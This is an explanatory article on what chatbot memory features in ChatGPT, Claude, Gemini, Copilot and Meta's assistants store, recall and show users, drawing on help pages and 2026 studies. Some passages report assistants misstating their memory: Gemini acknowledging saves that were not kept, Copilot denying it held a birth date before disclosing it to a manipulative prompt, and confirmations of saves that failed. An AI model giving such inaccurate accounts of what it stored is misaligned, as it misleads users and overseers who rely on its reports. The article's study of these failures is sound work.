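# What chatbot memory features store and recall, and what users are told about it

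## What a chatbot keeps and what it can recall

Chatbot memory is a set of features that let an AI assistant keep information about a user and use it in later conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all offer it in some form. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March may get nut-free recipes in June without bringing it up again. This saves effort, but it also means a chatbot can keep details that people mention in passing about their health, money or marriage after the conversation ends.

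Much of the confusion about chatbot memory arises because the word "memory" covers several separate parts of the system that do not always match: the program that writes the replies, the records a company holds, the settings page a user can open, and the answer an assistant gives when someone asks what it remembers.

### The context window

A large language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies, retains nothing from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", meaning that the model keeps nothing from earlier requests. The model can follow even a single chat only because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

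A model's context window is everything it can read while it writes a reply, including anything the product inserts about the user. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for Claude, compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the huge body of text the company used to train the model.

A memory feature is therefore a way of getting text about the user into that window. In *PersistBench* (2026), a test of the unwanted effects of stored memories, researchers write this as a formula. If *M* is the list of statements on file about a user and *q* is the new question, the simplest design gives the model the prompt

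*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

where the double bar means joining one piece of text to the other. Apart from its training, the model has only *p* to work from. A stored fact that the product leaves out of *p* has no effect on the reply, however long the company has held it. A stored fact inside *p* can affect any reply, whether or not the question has anything to do with it.

The programmer Simon Willison ran into the second case in 2025. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume and getting a picture with a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. He lives in Half Moon Bay but had not asked for a sign. At the time, ChatGPT kept a running summary of a user's past conversations and inserted it at the start of each new chat, so the town's name was in the context window before he typed anything.

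### Where a user's words can persist

A chatbot company stores much more than reaches the model's context window. A single message can end up in seven kinds of places, and the assistant can later draw on only some of them.

The most obvious thing a chatbot keeps is the chat history, the stored transcripts of past conversations. A later chat can use it if the product searches or summarizes old transcripts and the user's settings allow that. With those functions off, the transcripts stay stored, but later chats don't use them. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, turning memory off does not delete past chats, and turning it on again may produce new memories from them.

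A saved memory is a short written entry about the user, such as "User is vegetarian", that the assistant can recall. The product stores it separately from the chat it came from, so deleting that chat does not necessarily remove the memory.

For synthesized memory, a background process writes an account of the user from many conversations and keeps rewriting it. OpenAI calls its version of this process "dreaming". The assistant can recall this account too, but the account's wording may not match anything the user typed, which makes it harder to trace a statement back to the chat that prompted it.

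In later chats, the assistant can also read documents the user has uploaded and apps the user has connected, such as a mailbox, for as long as it has access. Disconnecting a mailbox ends that access but does not delete earlier conversations that used its contents.

Companies also keep logs for safety and debugging. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Assistants do not use these logs to personalize replies. However, OpenAI reserves the right to use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has switched memory off.

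According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of chats to improve Google's services, and Google disconnects those chats from the user's account before sending them to outside firms. Google keeps these copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Gemini cannot recall the copies for the user because they are no longer linked to the account. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists four reasons staff or contractors may read user content: investigating abuse or security incidents, customer support, legal matters, and improving OpenAI's models unless the user has opted out.

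The last place is training data. ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Training adjusts a model that all users share and does not create a file on one person that the assistant can open later. Some recall is still possible, because language models sometimes reproduce text they were trained on, whoever is asking. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of five commercial chatbots, notes that reliably removing such text from a model remains an open problem.

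### Four questions that come apart

A user can ask whether the company keeps a piece of information, whether the assistant can recall it in a later chat, whether the product shows it to the user, and how the model's replies describe it. The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Google, for example, keeps reviewed chats that Gemini can't recall. If a user deletes every conversation and then asks Gemini about them, it might correctly answer that it can't recall any, but Google still has copies of any that were reviewed.

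A chatbot can also recall information that its memory page doesn't show. Jarin and colleagues invented two users with about 83 personal attributes each, chose rare values to rule out lucky guesses, and mentioned the attributes in ordinary chats about everyday tasks. They then deleted the chat history and compared what the chatbots' memory pages displayed with the answers to direct questions such as "Do you remember my…?" On average, the questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory pages did. The gap varied widely, and for Claude it was zero in this test. Two invented users is a small sample, but even one attribute that a chatbot recalls and its memory page omits is enough to show that information can be recallable without being displayed.

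ChatGPT can also save something without showing its "memory updated" message. Zaman and Hoque (2026) report in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that this happened in their own trials, but they don't say how often.

A chatbot's statements about what it has stored can be wrong in either direction. In one exchange from the FORGETMENOT audit, Copilot denied having the user's birth date when the researchers asked for it directly, then disclosed it in response to a manipulative prompt. It is harder to establish that a chatbot has claimed to save something it did not. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text containing phrases like "remember this", Gemini acknowledged saving 82.3% of the attributes on average, but their later checks found only 44.6% in its memory. They do not compare the two figures themselves, and the comparison is rough. The team had deleted the chat history before checking,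 so some details may have existed only in the transcripts, and they counted a detail as absent if none of their questions drew it out.

A chatbot can say "I've saved that" when nothing was saved, because the model writes the sentence but other software does the saving, and the save can fail. Nothing about a language model makes it wait for a save to succeed before announcing it. *Jarvis* (2026) addresses this with a voice assistant design in which the assistant announces a save only after the system has confirmed the write.

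Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, notes that an assistant can stop repeating a fact that is still in its memory, so its silence isn't good evidence of deletion either. Ramesh tested an experimental memory attached to Google's Gemma 3 models and found that excluding the stored rows of an exchange led to fewer disclosures than telling the model to forget. Even with the rows excluded, an attack could tell the edited memory from one that had never held the record.

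### An epilepsy diagnosis in an email

Suppose an employee types this into a chatbot: "Help me email my manager to ask for a later start. I have epilepsy and mornings are the worst time for me." Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, someone who wants an adjustment at work because of epilepsy has to tell the employer that this is the reason, according to *Epilepsy in the Workplace and the ADA* from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these rules. The employer must then keep the diagnosis confidential, with a few exceptions, and may not tell co-workers that the person is receiving an accommodation, even if they ask. These duties bind the employer. The chatbot company has now received the same information, only because the employee wanted help with the wording.

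The sentence goes first into the context window, where the model reads it and drafts the email. It goes in again with each follow-up, such as "make it shorter". When the chat ends the model retains nothing. The product and the company may retain a good deal:

| Place | What it could hold | Can a later chat bring it up? | Where the user might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The request, plus every draft that repeats the diagnosis | Yes, if the product draws on past chats | The list of past chats |
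| Saved memory | "User has epilepsy" | Yes | Memory settings, if they list entries |
| Synthesized memory | A line linking the seizures to the job and the morning fatigue | Yes | A memory summary, possibly with gaps |
| Files and connected apps | The sent email, the manager's reply, a doctor's letter | Yes, while the assistant has access | The mailbox or file library |
| Safety and debugging logs | A record of the entry after the user deletes it | Not for ordinary personalization | Not in the memory settings |
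| Reviewers' copies | The whole chat, without the account | No | Not in the memory settings |
| Training data | The text of the chat | Not as a memory of this user | Not in the memory settings |

None of this is certain to happen to any one message, but an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026) suggests that the second row is quite likely. Researchers put a passing remark touching on anxiety and numbers into chats about topics like organizing a garage or planning a dinner menu, then had five models write memory notes. The remark appeared in 78% to 100% of the notes, depending on the model. A diagnosis that explains the whole request is more central to the chat than that remark was, so it is probably at least as likely to be recorded.

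A few weeks later, the employee has second thoughts and deletes the chat, but "User has epilepsy" may remain as a saved memory. Even if the employee deletes that too, the sent email stays in the mailbox, and the assistant can find the diagnosis there again if the mailbox is connected. OpenAI tells users to go through the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files, and connected apps. A reviewer's copy would remain even after the employee had cleared all of these. Unlinking that copy from the employee's account does not by itself remove a name the employee typed into the email.

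Suppose the employee does nothing and, the next spring, asks for a cover letter for a different job. Before an offer, the law bars the new employer from asking about epilepsy and does not require the applicant to mention it unless the application process itself calls for an accommodation. But if the saved entry is in the context window, the draft could include a line about flexible mornings. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant inserted a stored fact about one researcher's typing speed into her unrelated emails. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini the ability to send email and recorded a 31.9% leakage rate for stored details that appeared nowhere in the current conversation, though their test used adversarial or accidental prompts rather than normal requests.

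Alarmed, the employee asks the assistant what it knows about their health. The answer depends on what the product has placed in the context window for that reply. If the health entry is not there, the model may say it has no health information even though the entry is still in storage. The model also cannot see the logs, the reviewers' copies or the list of chats set aside for training.

### Deciding what to disclose

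People make these decisions with a poor understanding of the system. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 users in China. Some believed that memory ended with the chat window, some thought that remembering meant training the model on their words, and others said they did not know. A person who thinks memory ends with the window will open a new chat and feel safe, but this doesn't delete a saved entry. A person worried about training may withhold details or switch training off, but an entry already saved can remain.

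Whether it matters more what a chatbot keeps or what it can recall depends on whom the user is worried about. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States and found that a single disclosure had two recipients, the assistant and the company behind it. Six participants found it freer or easier to tell an assistant about a disability than to tell people, often because it would not judge them. Three thought first of the company and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. An empty memory page does not address this second group's worry, which is about what the company keeps. Someone who shares a laptop with a partner has more reason to care about what the assistant might bring up on screen.

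Survey evidence suggests that people would behave differently if they were told honestly what a tool keeps and shares. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI tool to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool didn't save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would still prefer the AI tool if the images went to a technology company.

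Users can correct or delete only what they can find, so the visible part of memory matters. The model's answers about its memory also matter, because users ask for them and OpenAI's help page suggests doing so.

Some people need these answers because they want the assistant to remember. Seven of the 12 people in the disability study welcomed an assistant that carried such information forward, since it spared them from explaining themselves again. For them, the dangerous error is being told that something was saved when it wasn't. Someone who believes the assistant has saved a seizure trigger will stop mentioning it and assume the next suggestion takes it into account.

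## How the major assistants write, recall and display memories

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI use different mixes of saved memories, synthesized memory and past chats. OpenAI and Microsoft changed theirs in 2026.

The assistants differ most in when they write memories. Entries that an assistant writes during a chat are easy to read and check, but they can stay unchanged long after they stop being true. A background process can keep the assistant's account of the user up to date, but its rewrites can also change text the user has already checked.

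Jarin and colleagues note that memory designs vary from company to company and that the details are not public, so outsiders depend largely on help pages, announcements and exported data. They list seven assistants with long-term memory, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Replika and Grok. All the products start with memory switched on except the assistant from the French company Mistral.

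### ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) told users they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. A parent who mentioned a toddler's love of jellyfish might later get a birthday card design with a jellyfish in a party hat. ChatGPT kept these saved memories as a list of short entries.

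To save a memory, the model calls a tool, meaning it produces a request in a fixed format that other software carries out. Zaman and Hoque found these writes recorded as "bio-tools" entries in users' ChatGPT data, so they could look at the message just before each one to see what had prompted it. In September 2024 OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice that let users quickly open the full list of memories.

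The list of saved memories was poor at keeping up with changes in a user's life. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current system, ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Entries tended to become outdated, as this one would once the trip was over. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the 2024 feature saved only what users explicitly told it to save, but OpenAI's launch post contradicts this.

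In April 2025 ChatGPT started to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the list. OpenAI called the new material "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats" and has since said it came from the first version of dreaming, its background process. Paying users got this first. In June 2025 free users got a lighter version, which provided short-term continuity from recent conversations. ChatGPT now had two kinds of memory, with a switch for each.

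The June 2026 version makes the background account the main memory. The Decoder describes it as a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel, in place of a list of separate facts. ChatGPT revises the profile as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States. The company says serving free users now takes about a fifth of the computing power it did before, which made it practical to include them.

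Some users can still switch back to the old list. *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes how that list now works for paying users on the web. ChatGPT ranks the entries by how recent they are and how often the user talks about the subject, and shows the lower-ranked ones in gray. Users can change an entry's priority or restore an earlier version of the whole list. OpenAI does not describe a version history for the profile, although users can correct the profile.

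OpenAI says less about how memories get into the context window. The summary that Simon Willison found in 2025 was added to the context window at the start of every new chat. OpenAI now tells users that ChatGPT looks for relevant context in their history when that is likely to improve the answer, not for every response. ChatGPT may also use remembered details in web searches, such as by adding a user's location or diet to a search for restaurants.

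The material ChatGPT can draw on depends on the user's plan and country. In June 2026, according to 爱范儿, it could use past chats, saved memories and custom instructions (standing directions the user writes) on the free and cheapest paid plans. The Plus and Pro plans added uploaded files and Gmail in some regions, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI leaves the new memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in its Enterprise product for regulated workplaces.

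Users can see what information ChatGPT uses in two places. The memory summary, a page in the settings, gives an overview of the profile and lets users correct it. The source list, under a reply, links to chats, memories, files or emails that contributed to it. Source lists came first, alongside the GPT-5.5 Instant model (Engadget, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*).

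OpenAI says that neither the memory summary nor the Sources display is complete. The summary "does not necessarily include every detail or source that Memory can reference", and "Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response." According to OpenAI, the summary may omit a detail because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for the summary, or comes from a source that the product does not display individually.

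### What OpenAI's recall scores measure

OpenAI compared three generations of its memory for paying users. The Decoder reports most of the success rates, and 爱范儿 gives all nine:

| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories plus first dreaming | 2026: current dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
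| Staying current over time | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

To test recall, OpenAI gave the model prompts that required a fact about the user and scored whether the reply used the fact correctly. In its announcement's example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash control. ChatGPT gives a general shopping list without memory, but names parts that fit the photographer's camera, housing and lights when it has memory.

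The preference test checks, for example, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. In the third test, the right answer depends on how much time has passed. OpenAI's example is a user who has come home from Singapore and wants take-out that is still open. A system with a stale memory recommends 24-hour restaurants in Singapore.

The 82.8% is the share of test prompts for which ChatGPT's reply used the relevant information correctly, not the share of a user's facts that it keeps. About one prompt in six failed, and about one in four failed when the passage of time mattered. The scores don't show whether ChatGPT never recorded the fact, lost it in a rewrite, or had it in the context window and ignored it.

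The company reported these results for its own product, and its announcement omits the number of prompts, the details of the grading, and whether the same underlying model answered in all three years. If the models changed, some of the improvement may be unrelated to memory. The very low 2024 score for staying current is still plausible, because no background process revised the list.

The tests also focus on prompts where memory should help. They do not directly measure how often a system uses a stored fact where it doesn't belong, as when Willison's home town appeared on a sign behind his dog, so a system could score well on recall and still make this mistake often.

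### Claude

Claude's memory consists of short files, each on one topic, which the user can open and edit. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude writes to these files during a conversation. It saves details on its own, and the user can also tell it to "remember this". If someone mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can use the new date in the next conversation.

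The previous version summarized conversations into a single account of the user and updated it only every 24 hours, so a change the user mentioned in passing might not reach other chats until the next day. Direct requests to remember something took effect at once. A small number of Team and Enterprise organizations still use this version.

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* also presents the topic files as easier to correct. A user whose company has changed its name can update the name in one file, and later conversations will use the new one. Claude Cowork, a product that carries out longer tasks, uses the same files as long as it runs on Anthropic's servers and not on the user's computer. Details from a Cowork task can then appear in an ordinary chat, and vice versa.

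Projects, which are workspaces for related chats and files, have their own memories. If a consultant keeps one project for each client, information from the first client's project goes into that project's memory, and chats in the second client's project can't use it. Ordinary chats outside any project can use it if the consultant has memory turned on. To seal a project off completely, the consultant has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page. The older version kept each project's memory separate without this step, so users who learned the old rule may not realize the step is now needed.

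Chat search is a separate function with its own switch. On paid plans, Claude can search past conversations when the user asks something like "What did we discuss about the budget?" The software finds relevant passages and places them in the context window, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and the reply links to the original chats. A search inside a project covers only that project's chats, and a search elsewhere covers only chats outside projects. Anthropic has designed Claude not to search chats in which it used the user's linked financial accounts.

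This makes chat search easier to notice than the use of topic files. The help article does not describe a similar sign when a topic file influences an ordinary reply, and it does not specify whether a new chat receives every topic or only the relevant ones.

Anthropic says "Everything Claude remembers is listed under Topics" on its memory page, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes about its own page. "Everything" here refers to the memory files. Claude can also search past chats, which are in the chat history, so a user who wants to know everything Claude could bring up has to check both.

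Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, free and paid, but it leaves out health and other sensitive topics unless the user opts in. In most organizations created on or after October 31, 2026, memory is on by default for each member. In older ones, each member has to turn it on, and the organization's owners can disable it for everyone.

### Gemini

Google first announced, in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025), that Gemini could find relevant past chats and use them in a reply, for example to summarize an earlier conversation. A later Google announcement, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, describes a feature that needs less prompting. Gemini remembers key details and preferences and uses them to make later conversations more relevant.

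Google says in the October 2026 version of its privacy pages that the Memory feature refers to stored chats and uses them to generate "personalised insights". It lists these insights, along with chat summaries, among the content that Gemini creates and Google collects. So Gemini's memory involves new text about the user as well as the transcripts. Google gives far less detail about how Gemini writes or revises the insights than OpenAI gives about dreaming.

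Google deletes stored Gemini activity, including chats, after 18 months by default. Users can change this period to 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

When a user asks Gemini to remember something, it may save the request in a separate list, called "Instructions for Gemini" or, in some regions, "Saved info". Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, an older help page, gives examples such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car". An instruction stays until the user deletes it, but the chats behind an insight may expire.

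Besides its own conversations, Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos and Search history through a feature called Personal Intelligence, if the user has granted access. Google's *Make the switch* gives the example of a trip to Barcelona, for which Gemini might use an earlier chat comparing hotels. The same announcement introduces a way to import memories from other chatbots. The user pastes a prompt supplied by Gemini into the other app, then pastes the resulting summary of their preferences back into Gemini. Any mistakes in that summary could be imported too.

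Eligible users can read, edit and delete what Gemini has gathered in a memory summary. Google says they can also bring up the summary by asking Gemini, "What do you know about me?" The older help page describes a second display, a "Your saved info" label among the sources at the bottom of a reply. Google warns there that Gemini may occasionally show the label by mistake, so it can appear on a reply that didn't use the saved information. OpenAI's warning about its source lists concerns missing items instead.

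Whether Gemini's memory is on by default may depend on where the user lives. When Google introduced the past-chats setting in Canada, it turned the setting on by default, and Jarin and colleagues describe Gemini's memory as on unless the user opts out. But where European Union or United Kingdom data protection law applies, Google names the user's consent as its legal basis for Memory.

### Copilot

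Microsoft released a new version of the Copilot app on August 18, 2026, and provides separate instructions for people who haven't updated. Microsoft says that Copilot in the new app remembers details such as the user's communication style, favorite topics, goals and recurring tasks. The settings contain a "Saved memories" switch, and a "Manage" button beside it lets the user view the memories and delete any of them.

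Microsoft explains more fully how Copilot Chat saves memories for people with a Microsoft 365 account. If someone tells Copilot to remember that they prefer Excel to PowerPoint for reports, a "Memory updated" notice appears. Microsoft says Copilot later merges related memories and updates outdated ones. This should keep the list short, but as with synthesized memory, it can make an entry harder to trace to one chat.

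Besides saved memories, Copilot can use a person's activity in Bing, Edge and MSN through a separate setting, "One shared experience", which also lets those products use Copilot chats. For example, MSN may show related content to someone who talks to Copilot about a vacation. Copilot could also give hiking suggestions to someone who reads about hiking on MSN, even if their saved memories don't mention hiking. Microsoft may also use saved memories and chat history to choose personalized advertisements for users who allow them and have no Microsoft 365 subscription.

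It is less clear whether the new switch is on by default, because Microsoft's page for the updated app explains only how to turn saved memories off. For the earlier app, Microsoft stated that personalization was on wherever it was available, and that users saw a notice at the start of their first few conversations and periodically after that. It was not available in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. Jarin and colleagues also list Copilot's memory as on by default, but they collected their data in June and July, before the updated app came out.

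Turning off personalization in the earlier Copilot app made Copilot forget its memories, according to Microsoft, but turning off saved memories in the new app leaves them in place until the user deletes them.

### Meta AI and Muse

Meta has two assistants with very different memories. Meta AI, the chatbot in the Meta AI app and on the company's website, keeps a list of details much like ChatGPT's original one. Meta advises users to include words like "remember" or "save" when they want the chatbot to save something, as in "Remember that I'm vegan." Meta AI may also save relevant details automatically, but it saves details on some topics only when explicitly asked.

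Each time Meta AI saves something, a "Memory updated" message appears in the chat, and tapping it opens the list of saved memories. If Meta AI can't save a detail the user asked it to save, it is supposed to say so. The help article doesn't mention a background process that revises the entries.

When a user adds several accounts to Meta's Accounts Center, the company's shared settings page, Meta AI remembers details from chats across all of them. Meta also personalizes replies with information from outside the memory list, including the user's age, gender and location, and interests inferred from activity on its other products.

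TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse, the personal agent that Meta was advertising by September 2026, builds continuously updated profiles of its users and their contacts, some of whom have never used Muse. The report is based on internal instructions that the magazine reviewed. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that Meta's apps have 3.9 billion users, whose information could end up in Muse's memory of somebody's friends and family.

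In *Meta's Muse AI Profiles Users and Non-Users Hourly*, which largely retells TIME's report, Cross (2026) gives an update interval of one hour and a total of 4 million active users. Cross also describes a conflict between Meta's statement that each copy of Muse runs in its own isolated virtual machine and shares no data with other copies, and the instructions TIME saw, which tell Muse to share "anonymized insights across its system". Anonymizing the insights might protect individuals, but sharing them is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement.

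Internal instructions show what Meta designed Muse to do, but not how much it has recorded about any one person or how accurately. They are still better evidence of how the memory works than a help page, because Meta did not write them for the public. A person who doesn't use Muse but appears in a friend's profile has no Muse settings to check.

### Out-of-date and mistaken memories

OpenAI gives a score for staying current, but the help pages for the other assistants give no comparable figure. Independent researchers studied stale memory throughout 2026, but they mostly tested models with experimental or open-source memory systems. Their results show how these designs can fail, but don't measure how often Claude or Gemini fails.

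A background rewrite can drop a fact. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a simulated user says once, in the fourth session, that she is loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence. Other people's favorite brands come up in later sessions. One memory system kept a running summary of everything. After 25 sessions, the summary was 1,057 words long and included the brand, and the assistant answered correctly. After 50 sessions, the summary had grown to 1,943 words but no longer mentioned VelvetEssence, and the assistant replied that it did not have the information.

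A second system, with a different model, wrote separate notes. After 25 sessions it had no note of VelvetEssence and replied that it didn't know. After 50 sessions it had 126 notes, none of which mentioned the brand, and it answered "LushLuxe", the favorite of the user's college roommate. This is worse for the user than forgetting, because a confident wrong answer gives no hint that anything is missing. The example covers only one fact in one simulated history, but the same confusion over a medicine or an allergy could harm the user.

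Other memories become wrong because the user's life changes. *STALE* (2026) tests whether assistants notice when a new fact cancels an old one without directly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work might mention months later that they have broken a leg. They haven't said that they no longer cycle, but the assistant should stop suggesting bike routes. Each test scenario has an old situation, a new one, and three questions. The full version hides these in 50 sessions of conversation, totaling about 150,000 tokens (pieces of words).

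Storing the new fact does not solve the problem, as the title of *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) suggests. The researchers write the memory as a set of dated entries,

*M* = {(*t*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ)}

where *e*ᵢ is an entry and *t*ᵢ is its date. An assistant can have both the cycling entry and the broken leg in *M* and still base its answer on the cycling. The researchers' remedy is to check the draft before the user sees it. A separate step lists the assumptions behind the draft and labels each one valid, stale or unknown, with the current value if the memory contains it. "The user cycles to work" would get the label "stale", and the assistant could then rewrite the answer.

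OpenAI's Singapore example is easier than the broken leg case because its entry contains a date, so the passage of time is enough to show that it needs revising. With the broken leg, the assistant has to connect the injury with a remark about commuting from months before.

Sometimes the model has the right information and doesn't use it. *MemUse* (2026) examined whether models work earlier details into a natural reply, rather than whether they can answer direct questions about them. In one set of 72 replies, 28 were generic and ignored the context, and another 19 recalled only the gist. Asking an assistant "Do you remember my allergy?" is therefore a weak test of whether it will consider the allergy when it suggests dinner.

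The best evidence from a real product concerns what ChatGPT saves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) compared people's saved memories with the conversations behind them and found that a large majority were based on what the user had said, though some went slightly beyond it. The researchers used a language model for the comparison and checked 50 of its judgments themselves. That model had no access to uploaded files, so some memories that looked unsupported may have been accurate.

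The same study found signs that existing memories influence new ones. If so, a small error could spread to later entries, and correcting the first might not correct the rest. The study covered individual saved memories, so its reassuring result may not apply to the prose profile that ChatGPT now writes from many chats.

Google says that after someone deletes or updates an email or a photo in a connected app, Gemini may take days to reflect the change. During that time, Gemini could still treat a canceled flight as part of a trip.

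### The assistants compared, late 2026

| Assistant | What triggers a write | Form of the record | How it changes | How it reaches a reply | Default | What the user can view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A request, or background review of past chats | Prose profile; some users can keep the older list | Background rewriting as chats and time go by | ChatGPT selects context it treats as relevant | On; off in some regulated workplaces | Memory summary and source lists, both incomplete according to OpenAI |
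| Claude | A request, or a detail that comes up in the chat | Short topic files, with separate project memory | Updates during chats; user edits | Topic files inform new chats; chat search on paid plans | On for personal accounts; varies at work | All topic files, according to Anthropic; searches appear as tool calls with links |
| Gemini | A request, or insights drawn from past chats | Generated insights, plus a list of instructions | New insights from stored chats; instructions stay until deletion | Insights, instructions and permitted Google apps personalize replies | On, according to Jarin and colleagues; relies on consent under EU and UK law | Memory summary for eligible users |
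| Copilot | A request, or key details from chats | Saved memories | Merging and updating, at least with Microsoft 365 accounts | Memories inform later chats; Bing, Edge and MSN activity can add to them | On in the earlier app; Microsoft's page for the new app gives no default | Saved memories in settings |
| Meta AI | A request, or a relevant detail in the chat | List of details | User deletions; no background revision described | Details and profile information personalize replies | Saves some details automatically | List of details, through "Memory updated" |
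| Muse | Ongoing profiling, according to TIME | Profiles of users and their contacts | Continuously; hourly according to Cross | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

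## What gets saved without a request

Unprompted saving is when an assistant saves a memory without the user asking it to. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI can all do this. In one screenshot from early 2026, a user types "I prefer work life balance." and ChatGPT saves "User prefers work-life balance".

A chatbot may save the same entry whether a user types "Remember that I'm vegetarian" or mentions being vegetarian while asking for lentil recipes, but only the first is a request to save it. Leaving the memory setting on permits saving in general, but it isn't a request to save any particular remark, and a user who has never opened the settings may not know the setting exists.

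Whether the user requested an entry is separate from whether it contains an inference. An unprompted entry can repeat the user's words exactly, but if someone asks only for lentil recipes and ChatGPT saves "User is vegetarian", the entry goes beyond what they said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed users inferences drawn from their own ChatGPT histories and found that their wishes ranged from blocking an inference altogether to correcting it or limiting its use.

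### The donated ChatGPT records

The most detailed evidence on unprompted saving comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, published in February 2026. It uses part of a larger dataset, which Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants used their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, then uploaded their conversations to the researchers' website for $5.

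The donated conversations were ordinary private chats, so they should be closer to normal use than chats with a public research chatbot, whose users know that others will read what they write. But people with chats they would hate to share had a reason not to donate.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used the records of 80 participants. Fifty-eight were men, two-thirds were under 35, and nearly all lived in the United States or Europe. Like Zaman and Hoque, the researchers located saved memories through their "bio" entries and looked at the user's message before each one. The 2,050 entries they found belonged to 65 people and came from 1,058 conversations, in which ChatGPT saved something after about one message in eleven.

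### How many entries followed a request

To find requests, the researchers searched the message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". This search found explicit requests in only 84 messages, or 4%. The researchers counted the other 96% of entries as memories that ChatGPT created without a request.

A keyword search will miss some requests, such as "From now on, call me Ana," which contains none of the listed terms. It will also count some messages that don't ask for memory, such as "Which store sells hiking boots?", because they contain a term like "store." The listed terms are all English, but nearly half of the users with saved memories mostly used other languages. Even if the search caught only a quarter of the real requests, 84% of the entries would still be unprompted.

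In their health audit, Zaman and Hoque searched for requests in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and got a similar figure of 95%. Kiran Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports an even higher one, with only 0.6% of 12,112 entries showing any sign of a request. Garimella calls this analysis a first pass, and used a language model to label the entries without explaining how it recognized a request. Both analyses count 766 users with memories and appear to draw on the same donations, so Garimella's is not a fully independent check on the health audit.

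### What the entries contain

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each entry using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of the entries. Names appeared in 41% of those, and details of a person's economic, social or cultural identity in 40%. About 7% of all entries contained what the GDPR calls special-category data, which includes religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and health. Health was the most common of these.

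Of the 65 people with saved memories, 91% had at least one entry containing personal data, and 54% had at least one in the special categories.

These percentages are approximate. When two of the researchers labeled 100 English entries themselves, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74% of the time. The 28% is best read as the share of entries whose own text contains personal details. The GDPR's definition of personal data is broader and covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so "User is learning Python" would probably count if it were stored in a named person's account.

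The study also found psychological information in 52% of entries. For this it used seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel:

| Category | Share of the psychological entries | Example of what ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | 73% | The user strongly wants to make meaningful changes in his life |
| Intentions | 16% | The user wants to focus on improving self-regulation |
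| Emotions | 14% | The user sometimes feels lonely despite having friends and family |
| Beliefs | 11% | The user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice, with limited access to doctors |
| Knowledge | 7% | The user did not know what a Gantt chart was |
| Percepts (how something feels to the user) | 7% | Marijuana helps the user slow down and not rush through tasks |
| Non-literal language | 2% | The user describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas |

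Many of the "psychological insights" in the 52% must be much more mundane than the entry about loneliness. The category of desires includes ordinary preferences and goals, so "User prefers concise answers" would seem to qualify. The model's labels matched the researchers' 93% of the time.
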